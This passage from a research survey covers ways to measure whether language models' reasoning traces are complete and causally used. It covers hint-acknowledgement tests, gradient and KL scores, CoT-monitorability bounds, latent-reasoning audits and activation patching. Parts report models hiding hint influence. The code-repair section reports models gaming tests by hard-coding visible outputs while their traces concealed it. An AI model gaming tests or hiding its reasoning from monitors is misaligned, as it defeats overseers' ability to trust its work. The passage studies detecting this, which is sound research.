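If the sensitivities add up to 2 over the prompt, 7 over the trace and 1 over the answer, then Grad-DE, the prompt's share, is 0.2 and Grad-Nec, the trace's share, is 0.7. The scores are sums over tokens, so a long trace may get a larger share just because it has more tokens, which makes it harder to compare models that write traces of different lengths. Gradients also describe only very small changes, and replacing a whole step could have a different effect.

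Each KL score has a variant that replaces the model under test with the reference model, so an outsider can calculate it from the text of the prompt, trace and answer alone. Jia and colleagues warn against relying on this variant to measure necessity. If the reference model can solve the problem from the prompt, the score stays low even when the model under test needed its trace. If the reference model depends heavily on the trace, the score can be high even when the model under test wrote the trace after settling on its answer.

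### Checking the scores against hints

To test whether the scores are valid, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA questions that contained a hint. They kept only the questions where the hint changed the model's answer. Four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that 89.4% of Qwen's traces and 54.3% of DeepSeek's did, so a valid score should rate Qwen higher.

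Answer entropy, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec all favoured Qwen by statistically significant margins. The difference in KL-Nec was also significant but in the wrong direction, because removing the trace changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. Jia and colleagues concluded that KL-Nec has a bias that makes it unreliable by itself, but they did not identify the cause. The cause may be that a hint gives the model an answer to copy. A model that loses its trace but can still attend to the prompt may repeat the hinted answer, which would keep KL-Nec low no matter how much the model had used its trace.

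The comparison is a weak test for the scores that passed. It includes only two models, so a score unrelated to completeness would rank them correctly half the time. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are also not independent, because they share a denominator. The significance tests show that the two models score differently, but the models differ in size, training and writing style as well as in how often they mention hints.

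*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that an unmentioned hint is a failure of completeness. If so, whether a trace acknowledges a hint is a reasonable standard for judging completeness scores. It is a poor standard for judging necessity scores, because a model can depend on its trace and still leave the hint out.

### When the model is almost certain

KL-DE has another problem with confident models. Jia and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty code and found that KL-DE varied strongly with the entropy of the model's answers, rising and falling instead of moving in one direction. Grad-DE varied much more smoothly over the same range.

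Suppose a model choosing between two options gives option 1 a probability of 0.999 when it can attend to everything, and 0.001 when the prompt is blocked. The KL divergence is about 9.9 bits. If the probability had instead fallen to 0.00001, the divergence would be about 16.6 bits. The model switches to option 2 in both cases, and the extra bits come entirely from the difference between two tiny probabilities.

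Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, often produces models this confident. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the gradient scores as their main measures and the KL scores as supplementary.

### How the scores move during training

Jia and colleagues also tracked the scores during training, so they could compare versions of the same model instead of two unrelated ones. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, they tried four procedures meant to weaken the direct link from prompt to answer. The *update mask* blocks attention from answer to prompt during the calculation of the model's update. The *gradient mask* leaves that calculation intact but stops the training signal from passing through the same link. In *CoT Gradient*, only the trace positions contribute directly to the update. *FACT* trains the model to cope with deliberate disturbances to its representation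 of the prompt.

The first task was arithmetic with a remark that a Stanford professor had guessed a particular answer. The guess was right three times out of four, so a model could reach about 75% accuracy by copying it. Under ordinary training, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four procedures substantially raised the share of traces that contained the guess. Answer entropy and Grad-DE fell, and Grad-Nec rose. CoT Gradient produced the clearest gains in completeness and necessity.

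A trace can mention a guess without the model using that mention. The researchers therefore changed the guess in the prompt or in the trace and measured how far each change shifted the answer:

$$\frac{|\text{KL}_{C}| - |\text{KL}_{P}|}{|\text{KL}_{C}| + |\text{KL}_{P}|}$$

The result is 1 if only the change in the trace matters and −1 if only the change in the prompt matters. It grew more negative under ordinary training. CoT Gradient and the two masks kept it near or above zero. FACT also improved on ordinary training, but less consistently.

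In the code-repair task, models of 4 and 12 billion parameters had to fix faulty programs to pass visible tests. Most learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table. The 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its traces almost never revealed the cheating. In one example, the trace repeated vague remarks about missing edge cases, while the answer contained a table of all eight visible test inputs.

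Models trained with CoT Gradient, FACT or the update mask still cheated, but the table usually appeared in the trace. These three procedures also lowered Grad-DE compared with ordinary training and the gradient mask, neither of which made cheating visible.

The result also held for an unfamiliar kind of hint. Jia and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. Models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary reinforcement learning followed the hints about equally often. But when the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, the hinted value appeared in about 90% of its traces, while mentions of it became less common during ordinary reinforcement learning.

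This is better evidence for the scores than the comparison of Qwen with DeepSeek, because the scores changed along with behaviour that the researchers measured separately. Some of this agreement may come from the design of the procedures, which restrict much the same route that Grad-DE measures. Jia and colleagues describe the scores as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests, and all the models they trained were small by current standards.

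### Whether completeness should ignore the question

An objection to $I(P; A \mid C)$ is that it requires a trace to replace the question, but good reasoning may rely on facts in the question without repeating them. A lawyer's note that "the second clause applies" is clear to a colleague who has the contract but useless to someone who doesn't, so this measure would count the note as incomplete.

One response is to train models to meet the strict standard. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) defines a model that writes a trace from the question and then predicts the answer from the trace alone. Because the question is unavailable at that last step, the model cannot ignore the trace.

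*CASE* (2026) describes a gentler method, which swaps the instruction for a different one, keeps the reasoning chain fixed, and trains the model to give the same answer. Reducing the instruction's effect lowers an upper bound on the answer's remaining dependence on it. The method also trains for sensitivity to differences between chains, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore both the instruction and the chain.

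These approaches could make traces easier to audit, but they would also push models to copy the question into every trace.

Another approach is to show the reader the question along with the trace, as human-style coverage ratings of written traces already do. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this approach for models that monitor another model's reasoning. The monitor sees both the prompt and the trace, and the relevant quantity is $I(A; C \mid P)$, the information about $A$ that the trace $C$ adds to the prompt $P$.

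They proved a limit on how useful a trace can be. Let $Y$ be something the monitor wants to know about the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests, and let $\delta$ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by seeing the trace in addition to the prompt. Then

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; C \mid P)}$$

with information in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the trace adds 0.02 nats about $Y$, even an ideal monitor gains at most 20 percentage points. A trace that adds nothing about the answer can't help at all, but adding something doesn't guarantee a gain, because the information may concern parts of the answer that have nothing to do with cheating. Real monitors do worse than the ideal when they misread the trace or misjudge the attribute.

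A third possibility is to keep $I(P; A \mid C)$ but split it. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, set out the necessary tools, although they used them to find repetitive steps within a trace and not to compare a trace with its prompt. Applied to prompt and trace, their identity becomes

$$I(P; A \mid C) = \text{Uni}(A : P \mid C) + \text{Syn}(A : P, C)$$

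The unique information, Uni, is what the prompt alone supplies and the trace lacks. The synergistic information, Syn, is available only from the prompt and the trace together.

Two invented cases show why the split is useful. One is the tutor's remark, in the version where half of the prompts contain it. In the other, a prompt describes a cheap train and a fast train in random order, and the model must answer "first" or "second". In half of the traces the model concludes that the cheap train is better, and in the other half that the fast one is. Neither the trace nor the prompt reveals the answer alone, but a reader with both can work it out.

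| Case | $I(P; A \mid C)$ | Unique to the prompt | Needs prompt and trace | $I(A; C \mid P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor's remark | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of trains | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The original measure gives both traces the same score, even though the reasoning about the trains is easy to follow and the arithmetic hides the reason for the answer. Either alternative distinguishes them. But the quantities in the split assume a reader with unlimited ability, who could solve Carmen's problem from the question alone. A trace with instructions to multiply each number of puzzles by its minutes and add the results, but no figures, would then appear to lack information that only the prompt holds.

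$I(A; C \mid P)$ or the synergistic part is more relevant to someone who monitors a model and can see its prompts. The strict measure is more useful for detecting a hidden influence, such as a hint that decided the answer. It is also high for some harmless traces, so a high value is a reason to inspect the trace but doesn't prove that something is wrong.

### Why the exact measures fail on continuous states

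These quantities, computed exactly, can't measure completeness for latent traces in designs like Coconut and CODI. The same prompt always produces the same vectors, so the vectors add no information to the prompt and $I(A; Z \mid P)$ is always zero. The estimate that Anwar and colleagues use in training has the same problem. They have the model write 16 traces for a prompt, then compare the answer's probability given its own trace with its average probability over all 16. With these latent designs, all 16 traces would be identical, so the difference would always be zero.

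The strict measure, $I(P; A \mid Z)$, fails in a different way, because it can be zero even for a trace that contains only a scrambled copy of the question. A latent trace from GPT-2 Small has 4,608 numbers. If no two prompts produce exactly the same numbers, a reader with unlimited ability could identify the prompt from the trace, so the prompt would add no information about the answer. Neither this zero nor the earlier one reflects the quality of the trace.

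A measure of completeness for latent traces must therefore specify a reader with limited abilities, as Xu and colleagues did in their definition of usable information. The model itself is one natural choice.

### Replacing written reasoning with a latent state

Seddik and Fard use the model as the reader in a substitution test. They take a question $x$ and an output that the model generated, and split the output into written reasoning $u$ and a final segment $v$. They then compare the model's predictions for each token of $v$ in two contexts. In one, the model has the question and the written reasoning. In the other, a latent trace $\mathbf{T}$ replaces the reasoning. The error is the average KL divergence over the $n$ tokens of $v$:

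$$\text{KL}(\mathbf{T}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big( P(\cdot \mid x, u, v_{<t}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x, \mathbf{T}, v_{<t}) \big)$$

To turn this into a percentage, they compare it with the error when nothing replaces the reasoning, written $\varnothing$:

$$R(\mathbf{T}) = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(\mathbf{T})}{\text{KL}(\varnothing)}$$

If leaving out the reasoning produces an error of 2 bits per token and the latent trace reduces it to 0.5, then $R$ is 75%. The original text would score 100%. A negative value means that the latent trace disturbs the model's predictions more than leaving out the reasoning does.

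This is the test for the property that Seddik and Fard call "causality". The question stays in the context throughout, so $R$ doesn't require the vectors to repeat facts from it, and it avoids the objection to the strict measure. Seddik and Fard use "completeness" differently, to mean that their four properties together are enough to make a set of latent states valid. In a valid set, a state can replace its text without changing what follows, and two inputs have the same state exactly when they lead to the same distribution of outputs. They proved that, over a finite set of inputs, a set of latent states is valid if and only if all four properties hold in their strongest form.

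The four properties are mathematical ideals, so they assess each one with an approximate measure and a control.

| Property | What they measure | When a method passes |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | $R(\mathbf{T})$ | $R$ is closer to 100% than to the score of random vectors |
| Minimality | How much the vectors alone help the model predict its output and restate the question | Result is closer to that of the output text than to that of the question text or of no input |
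| Separability | How often a linear map can match the vectors for two questions from one task to the right outputs | Better than an embedding of the question |
| Stability | How well the vectors reveal whether eight sampled outputs differ in meaning | Better than an embedding of the question |

The stability measure covers only half of the property, because Seddik and Fard have no measure yet for whether differently worded solutions with the same meaning get the same vectors.

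### The audit of six methods

Seddik and Fard audited three methods that need no training. Soft Thinking feeds the model a blend of token embeddings, each weighted by its token's probability, instead of the embedding of a single token. A second version adds random noise to the weights. Latent Thinking feeds back the last hidden state, as Coconut does, but in a model not trained to use it. They ran these methods on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 23 difficult reasoning tasks and 1 to 128 latent steps.

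All three methods failed on all four properties. The best $R$ was 34.2%, from Latent Thinking with 16 steps on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Replacing its vectors with those for a different question from the same task gave 34.1%, and random vectors gave 31.0%, so almost none of the benefit was specific to the question. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama, the $R$ of Latent Thinking fell from 16.0% with one step to −358% with 128 steps.

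The other three methods, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, train the model to reason with latent states. CoLaR samples each latent step from a learned distribution and determines when to stop. Seddik and Fard tested published versions on GSM8K. The table gives $R$ for the right vectors and two controls, along with each model's accuracy.

| Base model | Method | $R$, right vectors | $R$, another question's vectors | $R$, random vectors | Accuracy |
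|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 89.0% | 39.9% | 64.2% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SIM-CoT | 92.2% | 45.8% | 74.1% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CoLaR | 2.1% | −104% | 4.7% | 25.5% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 83.8% | 55.5% | 16.3% | 42.5% |
| GPT-2 | SIM-CoT | 76.5% | 38.6% | 10.1% | 39.3% |

CODI and SIM-CoT passed the tests for every property except minimality. CoLaR passed only those for separability and stability, and its stability score of 62.6% was barely above the 60.2% for an embedding of the question.

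The controls suggest that the high percentages partly reflect something other than reasoning about the problem. Random vectors contain nothing about the problem, yet on Llama they recovered 64% of the written reasoning's effect when they replaced CODI's vectors and 74% when they replaced SIM-CoT's. These models were trained with vectors at the latent positions, so leaving the positions out probably disturbs them in ways unrelated to lost reasoning. On GPT-2, vectors from another question did much better than random ones, which suggests that part of each latent trace is common to all the problems.

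To allow for this, we can take the gap between the better of the two controls and 100%, and calculate how much of it the right vectors close. On Llama they close about 69% of the gap for CODI and 70% for SIM-CoT, and on GPT-2 about 64% and 62%. All four results are roughly two-thirds, which puts them closer together than the original percentages.

Training made a difference. Without it, Latent Thinking scored 14.2% with one step on the same small Llama and the same problems, below the 17.7% for random vectors. Within the trained methods, questions with low $R$ were also more likely to have wrong answers.

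The minimality results show how much a trace's score depends on whether the model also sees the question. For this measure, Seddik and Fard gave the model only the latent trace, asked for the answer, and checked how well it predicted its own earlier output. A score of 0% means the vectors helped no more than an empty trace, and 100% means they helped as much as the output text. CODI on Llama scored 4.3%, only slightly above the 3.5% for random vectors, although its $R$ was 89.0%. SIM-CoT scored 10.4%. CoLaR showed the opposite pattern, scoring 28.3% on minimality but 2.1% on $R$.

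The low scores for CODI and SIM-CoT could mean that their vectors depend on the question for much of their content. That would fit Dilgren and Wiegreffe's decoding experiments, in which CODI's latent states mostly held intermediate results and not the numbers used to compute them. But the models may also have done badly because they weren't trained to read latent states without a question. A researcher could separate these explanations by training and comparing three decoders, one on the vectors alone, one on the question alone, and one on both.

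$R$ is hard to interpret when the written reasoning makes little difference. If the error is only 0.02 bits without the written reasoning and 0.03 bits with a latent trace in its place, $R$ is −50%, even though both errors are negligible. This could easily happen on the logic puzzles where Dilgren and Wiegreffe's latent models almost always reached their final answer without any latent states. Researchers should therefore report $\text{KL}(\varnothing)$ next to $R$.

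The score also depends on how complete the written reasoning is. Suppose the written reasoning for Carmen's problem leaves out the tutor's remark, and the model answers 75 because the remark is still in the prompt. A latent trace that perfectly reproduced the effect of that reasoning would score 100%, and it could leave out the remark too. $R$ measures how well a latent trace replaces a written one, so a high score is evidence that the latent trace is complete only to the extent that someone has tested whether the text is.

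## Causal relevance of a trace

A latent trace scores well on $R$ if it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. To test causal relevance, an experimenter instead damages or replaces part of a trace and measures how much the answer changes. The earlier definition of causal relevance doesn't specify which replacement to use or what to do with the rest of the trace, and either choice can determine the result.

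Suppose an experimenter changes the second line of Carmen's written solution from 5 × 8 = 40 to 5 × 8 = 45. If the third line, 30 + 40 = 70, stays in place, the model will probably copy its answer, 70, from that line. If the model has to rewrite the third line, it will probably write 30 + 45 = 75 and answer 75. Keeping the later lines measures only the edited line's direct influence on the answer, while having the model rewrite them also captures the influence that passes through those lines.

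The experimenter must also choose what to compare. Many studies report the flip rate, the share of answers that change. It misses smaller shifts, since an answer whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.6 usually hasn't flipped. Accuracy is a worse measure because it stays the same if the intervention corrects as many answers as it makes wrong.

### Editing the text

Lanham and colleagues introduced the usual set of edits to written traces in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

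| Edit | What the model receives | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The beginning of its trace, after which it must answer | It had not settled on the answer by that point |
| Inserted error | Its trace up to one step, with a mistake in that step, to continue from there | Later steps build on what the earlier text says |
| Paraphrase | The beginning of its trace in other words, to continue from there | The exact wording matters, as it would in a private code |
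| Filler | A row of dots in place of the trace | The content of the trace matters, not just the extra positions |

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (2023) found that models relied heavily on their traces for some tasks and mostly ignored them for others. On most tasks, larger models relied on them less. Replacing a trace with dots did not raise accuracy above that of answering without one, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals. These results describe models from 2023, but researchers still use the same edits to test traces.

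All four edits put the model in a position it would rarely reach by itself. A model may correct an inserted error and so give the same answer even though it was reading its trace closely. Du and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that mask or replace tokens, because the model may be able to infer the original content from the remaining text.

### Resampling from the model's own steps

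Du and colleagues leave the text as it is and measure how each step changes where the model is likely to end up. For a trace with steps $a_1, \dots, a_T$, let $s_t$ be the prompt followed by every step before $a_t$. They define

$$V(s_t) = \Pr(\text{original answer} \mid s_t), \qquad Q(s_t, a_t) = \Pr(\text{original answer} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here $A$ is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning (not the answer, as elsewhere). To estimate it, Du and colleagues have the model write 50 continuations from just before the step and 50 from just after, and count how many reach the trace's original answer. In the geometry solution described earlier, the model's check on the problem setup had an advantage of zero, while its similar-looking check on the placement of one point had an advantage of about 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. They also calculate a version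 that counts correct answers instead.

Estimates from 50 continuations at each point are so noisy that, in the worst case, only a difference in probability of about 0.28 or more can be detected reliably. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations at each point. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the probability stays constant over a stretch of steps and then jumps, which lets them pool the continuations within each stretch. They call a step consequential if the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and they can locate it at that one step.

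To check these labels, they randomly split the continuations in half and labelled the steps using only one half. Between 97% and 99% of the consequential steps met the same standard in the other half, compared with 10% to 36% of the steps chosen by an ordinary test on each step separately. The method does worse when the probability climbs gradually. In simulations where the climb took five steps, it attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time.

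The main data were solutions by three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which wrote ten solutions to each of 180 mathematics problems. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 1.8% of the steps in one test set from the smallest model. In correct solutions, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were the most likely to be consequential. In wrong solutions, the step that stated the final answer was the most likely to be consequential, which suggests that the model often made up an answer at the end instead of working towards it.

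### When a necessary step has no advantage

A model that can multiply will write 5 × 8 = 40 almost every time it solves Carmen's problem. The probability of reaching 70 is then close to 1 before and after that line, so the line's advantage is close to zero, even though changing the 40 to 45 would probably make the model answer 75. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. They don't consider this a flaw, because they want to measure how much a step changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the solution logically requires the step.

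They also prove how advantage relates to a more demanding comparison, between the step and whatever else the model might have written in its place:

$$A_{\text{alternatives}}(s, a) = \frac{A(s, a)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes step $a$ at that point. Suppose the model writes a step 95% of the time and then always reaches its original answer, but reaches it only 60% of the time after writing anything else. The probability before the step is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98, so the advantage is only 0.02. Dividing by 0.05 gives 0.4, the full difference between writing the step and not writing it. Du and colleagues did not test this measure, because it requires a rule for when two differently worded steps count as the same.

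The same issue affects one of their broader findings. When they turned on the smallest model's thinking mode, which makes it reason at greater length, the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the continuations they counted include full written reasoning. A high starting probability shows that the model reliably reaches the answer, perhaps by writing out every step, but not that it already has the answer.

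### Whether a reader can spot the important steps

Du and colleagues then tested whether the text of a trace reveals which steps are consequential. They used four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters as judges. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the whole solution and one step, and estimated that step's advantage. They also fine-tuned the same four models on measured probabilities and called the results critics.

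The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a judge ranks the rare consequential steps above the others. Random guessing scores about 0.02. Because the labels come from samples, even an ideal judge would be expected to reach only about 0.6. The best judge that was prompted without fine-tuning scored 0.065. Fine-tuning improved scores a great deal, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

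| Fine-tuned critics | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Estimated ceiling for the score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Share of their top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |

Part of the success on wrong answers may be superficial, because the step that states a wrong answer is often the consequential one and is easy to recognise. Du and colleagues also suggest that an obvious mistake may be easier to spot than the idea that made a solution work. Solutions from the eight-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

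Critics with 27 billion parameters did about as well as those with 1.7 billion, which is some evidence that a low score reflects how little usable information about importance the text contains, rather than weak critics. This would make sense, because advantage compares what the model wrote with what it would otherwise have written, and the trace doesn't show the alternatives. A reader could understand every word of the check on the misplaced point and still have no way to know that about half of the continuations would have reached a different answer without it. Careful reading can reveal a wrong step, but finding the step that decided a correct answer takes experiments on the model.

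### Patching the hidden states behind the text

An experimenter can also leave the words alone and change the vectors the model computes as it reads them. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs, saves its hidden states from the first run, and copies some of them into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, the copied states contain something the model uses.

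*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) applies this to written traces. The experimenter runs the model with and without a chain-of-thought, then copies states from the run without one into the trace positions of the other. The score at layer $\ell$ is the drop in the log-probability of a reference answer $y$:

$$\Delta_{\text{CoT},\ell} = \max\big(0,\ \log P(y \mid x_c) - \log P(y \mid \text{patched } x_c)\big)$$

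where $x_c$ is the run with the trace. As a placebo, the experimenter patches the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the trace. Without the placebo, a large drop might show only that the model copes badly with foreign states anywhere. Blocking attention to the trace, as Jia and colleagues did, cuts a similar route, but they used no such placebo in the scores described earlier.

Patching can also add states instead of removing them. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied states from a run with written steps into a run that answers the same GSM8K question immediately, and measured the effect on accuracy. Unlike removing states, which tests whether the model needs them, this tests whether they are enough to help.

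*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports that copying the outputs of selected attention heads from runs with a trace into runs without one made the latter behave more like the former. Activations from a different question also had a weaker effect. Some of what the patch transfers is therefore not specific to the problem, and measuring how much requires a control that uses another question's activations.

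### Deleting latent states

Latent states have no words to edit, but an experimenter can overwrite them directly. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, did this with Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama and a four-billion-parameter Qwen. They replaced one of the six latent states with a vector of zeros, let the model recompute all the later states, and compared the answer with the original. For a change at state $t$ over $N$ problems, the flip rate is

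$$\text{Flip}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\tilde{y}_i^{(t)} \neq y_i\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the original answer to problem $i$ and $\tilde{y}_i^{(t)}$ is the answer after the change.

On GSM8K, several models reached flip rates of about 10% to 20% or higher. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, rates mostly stayed below 10%. The states differed in importance, and in several cases a middle one mattered most. Coconut models generally changed their answers more often than CODI models built on the same base model, and larger models changed theirs less often.

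Li, Bai and colleagues also zeroed individual states and measured how much this changed the model's answer predictions, decoded at each later state. In models that wrote out their steps, most of the influence passed from each step to the next. In latent models it often skipped intermediate states, and in Coconut it frequently went directly from an early state to the last. A person who decodes the states into a list of equations could therefore get the numbers right but the order of the computation wrong. The comparison with text is somewhat uneven because each written step was represented only by the vector at its end.

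Chang and colleagues deleted many states at once and tried several other interventions. The middle column gives the share of answers that changed, and the right-hand column gives the change in the log-probability of a target answer.

| Intervention | Answers that changed | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every latent state | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first latent state | 8.7% | −0.12 |
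| Turn an early state towards an answer-supporting vector | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early state one step along the answer's gradient | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Use the latent trace from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Use the written trace from another problem | 95.0% | −4.51 |

Removing the whole latent trace left nearly nine in ten answers unchanged, and keeping the first state preserved only two more in a hundred. These results support a much weaker claim than the paper's description of the early states as critical. If the logarithms are natural, removing the whole latent trace multiplied the target answer's probability by about 0.86 on average, whereas the wrong written trace multiplied it by about 0.01.

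### Swapping traces between problems

Replacing a problem's latent trace with one from another problem changed fewer answers than removing it. This suggests the model's answers in these tests depended more on having something at the latent positions than on having the right contents there.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between text and latent states. The researchers trained four open models with seven or eight billion parameters to reason with Coconut, using five latent states. They randomly swapped traces between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The table gives accuracy with the model's own trace, accuracy with a swapped trace, and the share of answers that changed.

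| Model | Written trace, own / swapped | Answers changed | Latent trace, own / swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% / 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% / 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% / 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% / 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% / 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% / 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% / 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% / 71.0% | 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that latent states in Coconut are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning. Their results suggest this for the models they tested, but they had trained those models on PrOntoQA, the logic puzzles that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent models could answer without any latent states. A model that didn't need its latent states in training is unlikely to start using them on unrelated questions. The result doesn't carry over to arithmetic, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping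 test showed some dependence on latent states.

The latent swaps changed up to 23.1% of answers but barely changed accuracy, so nearly as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Irrelevant states appear to have influenced the models on questions where they were already unsure.

Chang and colleagues instead interpret their swap as the transfer of a reasoning plan. They report that the other problem's latent trace shifted the model towards that problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written traces. But only 2.5% of answers changed, so the shifts must usually have been tiny. If a shift counts whenever the other answer becomes slightly more probable, a swap with no real effect would score near 50%.

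### Pushing a state in a chosen direction

Zhang and colleagues also tested small, targeted changes to the model's hidden states. They trained a probe to recognise a concept in these states, such as whether a request was harmful, and looked for the smallest change that would lower the probe's estimate. They applied the change to either the written steps or the latent states, and GPT-4o judged whether the model's response had changed as intended.

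For harmful requests, changing the written steps succeeded in 11.9% to 57.9% of cases, depending on the model, and changing the latent states succeeded in 0% to 9.6%. A second version of the test used edits meant to give the model a particular personality. In LLaMA 3 8B, editing the written steps raised the share of responses that fitted the target personality from 26% to 100%, while editing the latent states raised it only from 3% to 3.75%.

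The procedure edited a state only if the probe already detected the concept there. Low rates for latent states could therefore mean that few edits took place because the concept was stored elsewhere. There are also only five latent states to edit, compared with a whole passage of text. Refusing a harmful request or sounding cheerful is not multi-step reasoning, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether latent states contain intermediate results.

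Chang and colleagues got much larger effects by changing a single early state, which flipped 21.5% and 24.1% of answers. However, they made each edit along the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the probability of a chosen answer fastest, so the test was almost certain to find an effect unless the state had no influence at all.

These results show that someone can use the state to steer the model, but not that the model relies on it in an ordinary run. Removing every state changed less than half as many answers. When Chang and colleagues used such edits to improve the model, its accuracy on arithmetic rose by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

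### Patching an intermediate result

A more informative intervention replaces one specific piece of information. Suppose a researcher runs Carmen's problem again with nine sudokus instead of eight, so the sudokus take 45 minutes. They then copy the latent state $z_5$ from this run into the original one, where it had decoded to 40. If the model reads its intermediate result from that state, it should now answer 75.

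Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used activation patching on a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, on three-step arithmetic problems the third latent state held the first intermediate result and the fifth held the second. Patching confirmed that the model needed these results to perform well. *Scratchpad Thinking*, which also patched CODI, describes a similar alternation, with even-numbered states storing numbers and odd-numbered states carrying out operations. This agreement is encouraging, but both studies examined one small family of models on arithmetic.

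Researchers disagree about how much the latent states add overall. Cywiński and colleagues found that CODI did 4.88% better with latent reasoning than without it, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that it did 2.4% worse. Both findings are compatible with the patching result, because a model can read the 40 from a latent state whenever one is available and still work out the same sum inside its layers when it has to answer immediately. Comparing accuracy shows whether the model has another way to reach the answer, while patching shows which one it used in a given run.

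### What a null effect can mean

If an intervention does nothing, the obvious conclusion is that the trace doesn't matter, but several other explanations are possible.

The trace may hold the same information twice. If both $z_5$ and $z_6$ contain Carmen's 40, zeroing either one leaves the answer at 70, and only zeroing both would change it. Testing one state at a time would give each a flip rate of zero. Removing states in pairs or all together exposes this kind of redundancy. Redundancy among latent states doesn't explain why so few answers changed when Chang and colleagues removed the whole latent trace, since no latent state was left to hold a copy, but the model could still use the question.

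Later steps can also restore a result that an experimenter has removed. Li, Bai and colleagues let the model recompute the states after the one they zeroed, so a later state could rebuild the missing result from the question. Freezing the later states at their original values would prevent this, but those values come from a run in which nothing was missing, so they may already contain the removed result. The same dilemma arises with text. For example, the third line of Carmen's solution repeats the 40 from the second.

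Sometimes the answer is fixed before the step that the experimenter changes. Du and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model 100 online posts whose authors most readers had judged to be in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the researchers added a remark that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step.

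A researcher can decode the latent states in sequence to find when an answer or intermediate value first appears. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) does this for CODI on a task that applies a polynomial repeatedly, because a value that appears unusually early may come from a shortcut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe a study of CODI in which the model calculated the last step at the answer token, after the latent trace had ended. Changing the last latent states of such a model might have little effect because they come between the calculations that matter.

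### What a large effect can mean

Overwriting a latent state can have a large effect for reasons unrelated to the information in that state. In normal operation, a latent model never receives a vector of zeros as a thought, so its training did not prepare it for one. If its answer changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of a number stored in the state. Li, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that overwriting states, and zeroing in particular, may push the model outside its usual range.

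One experiment on CODI with Llama compared six replacements for a latent state: zeros, the average latent state, the average state for that position, and three versions with random noise. The same states tended to matter most whichever replacement was used, but the weaker and noisier replacements usually gave lower flip rates. The ranking of the states is therefore more trustworthy than the rates. It would be useful to compare zeroing one state with removing all of them in the same model. If zeroing one did more harm, the extra harm would have to come from the zeros.

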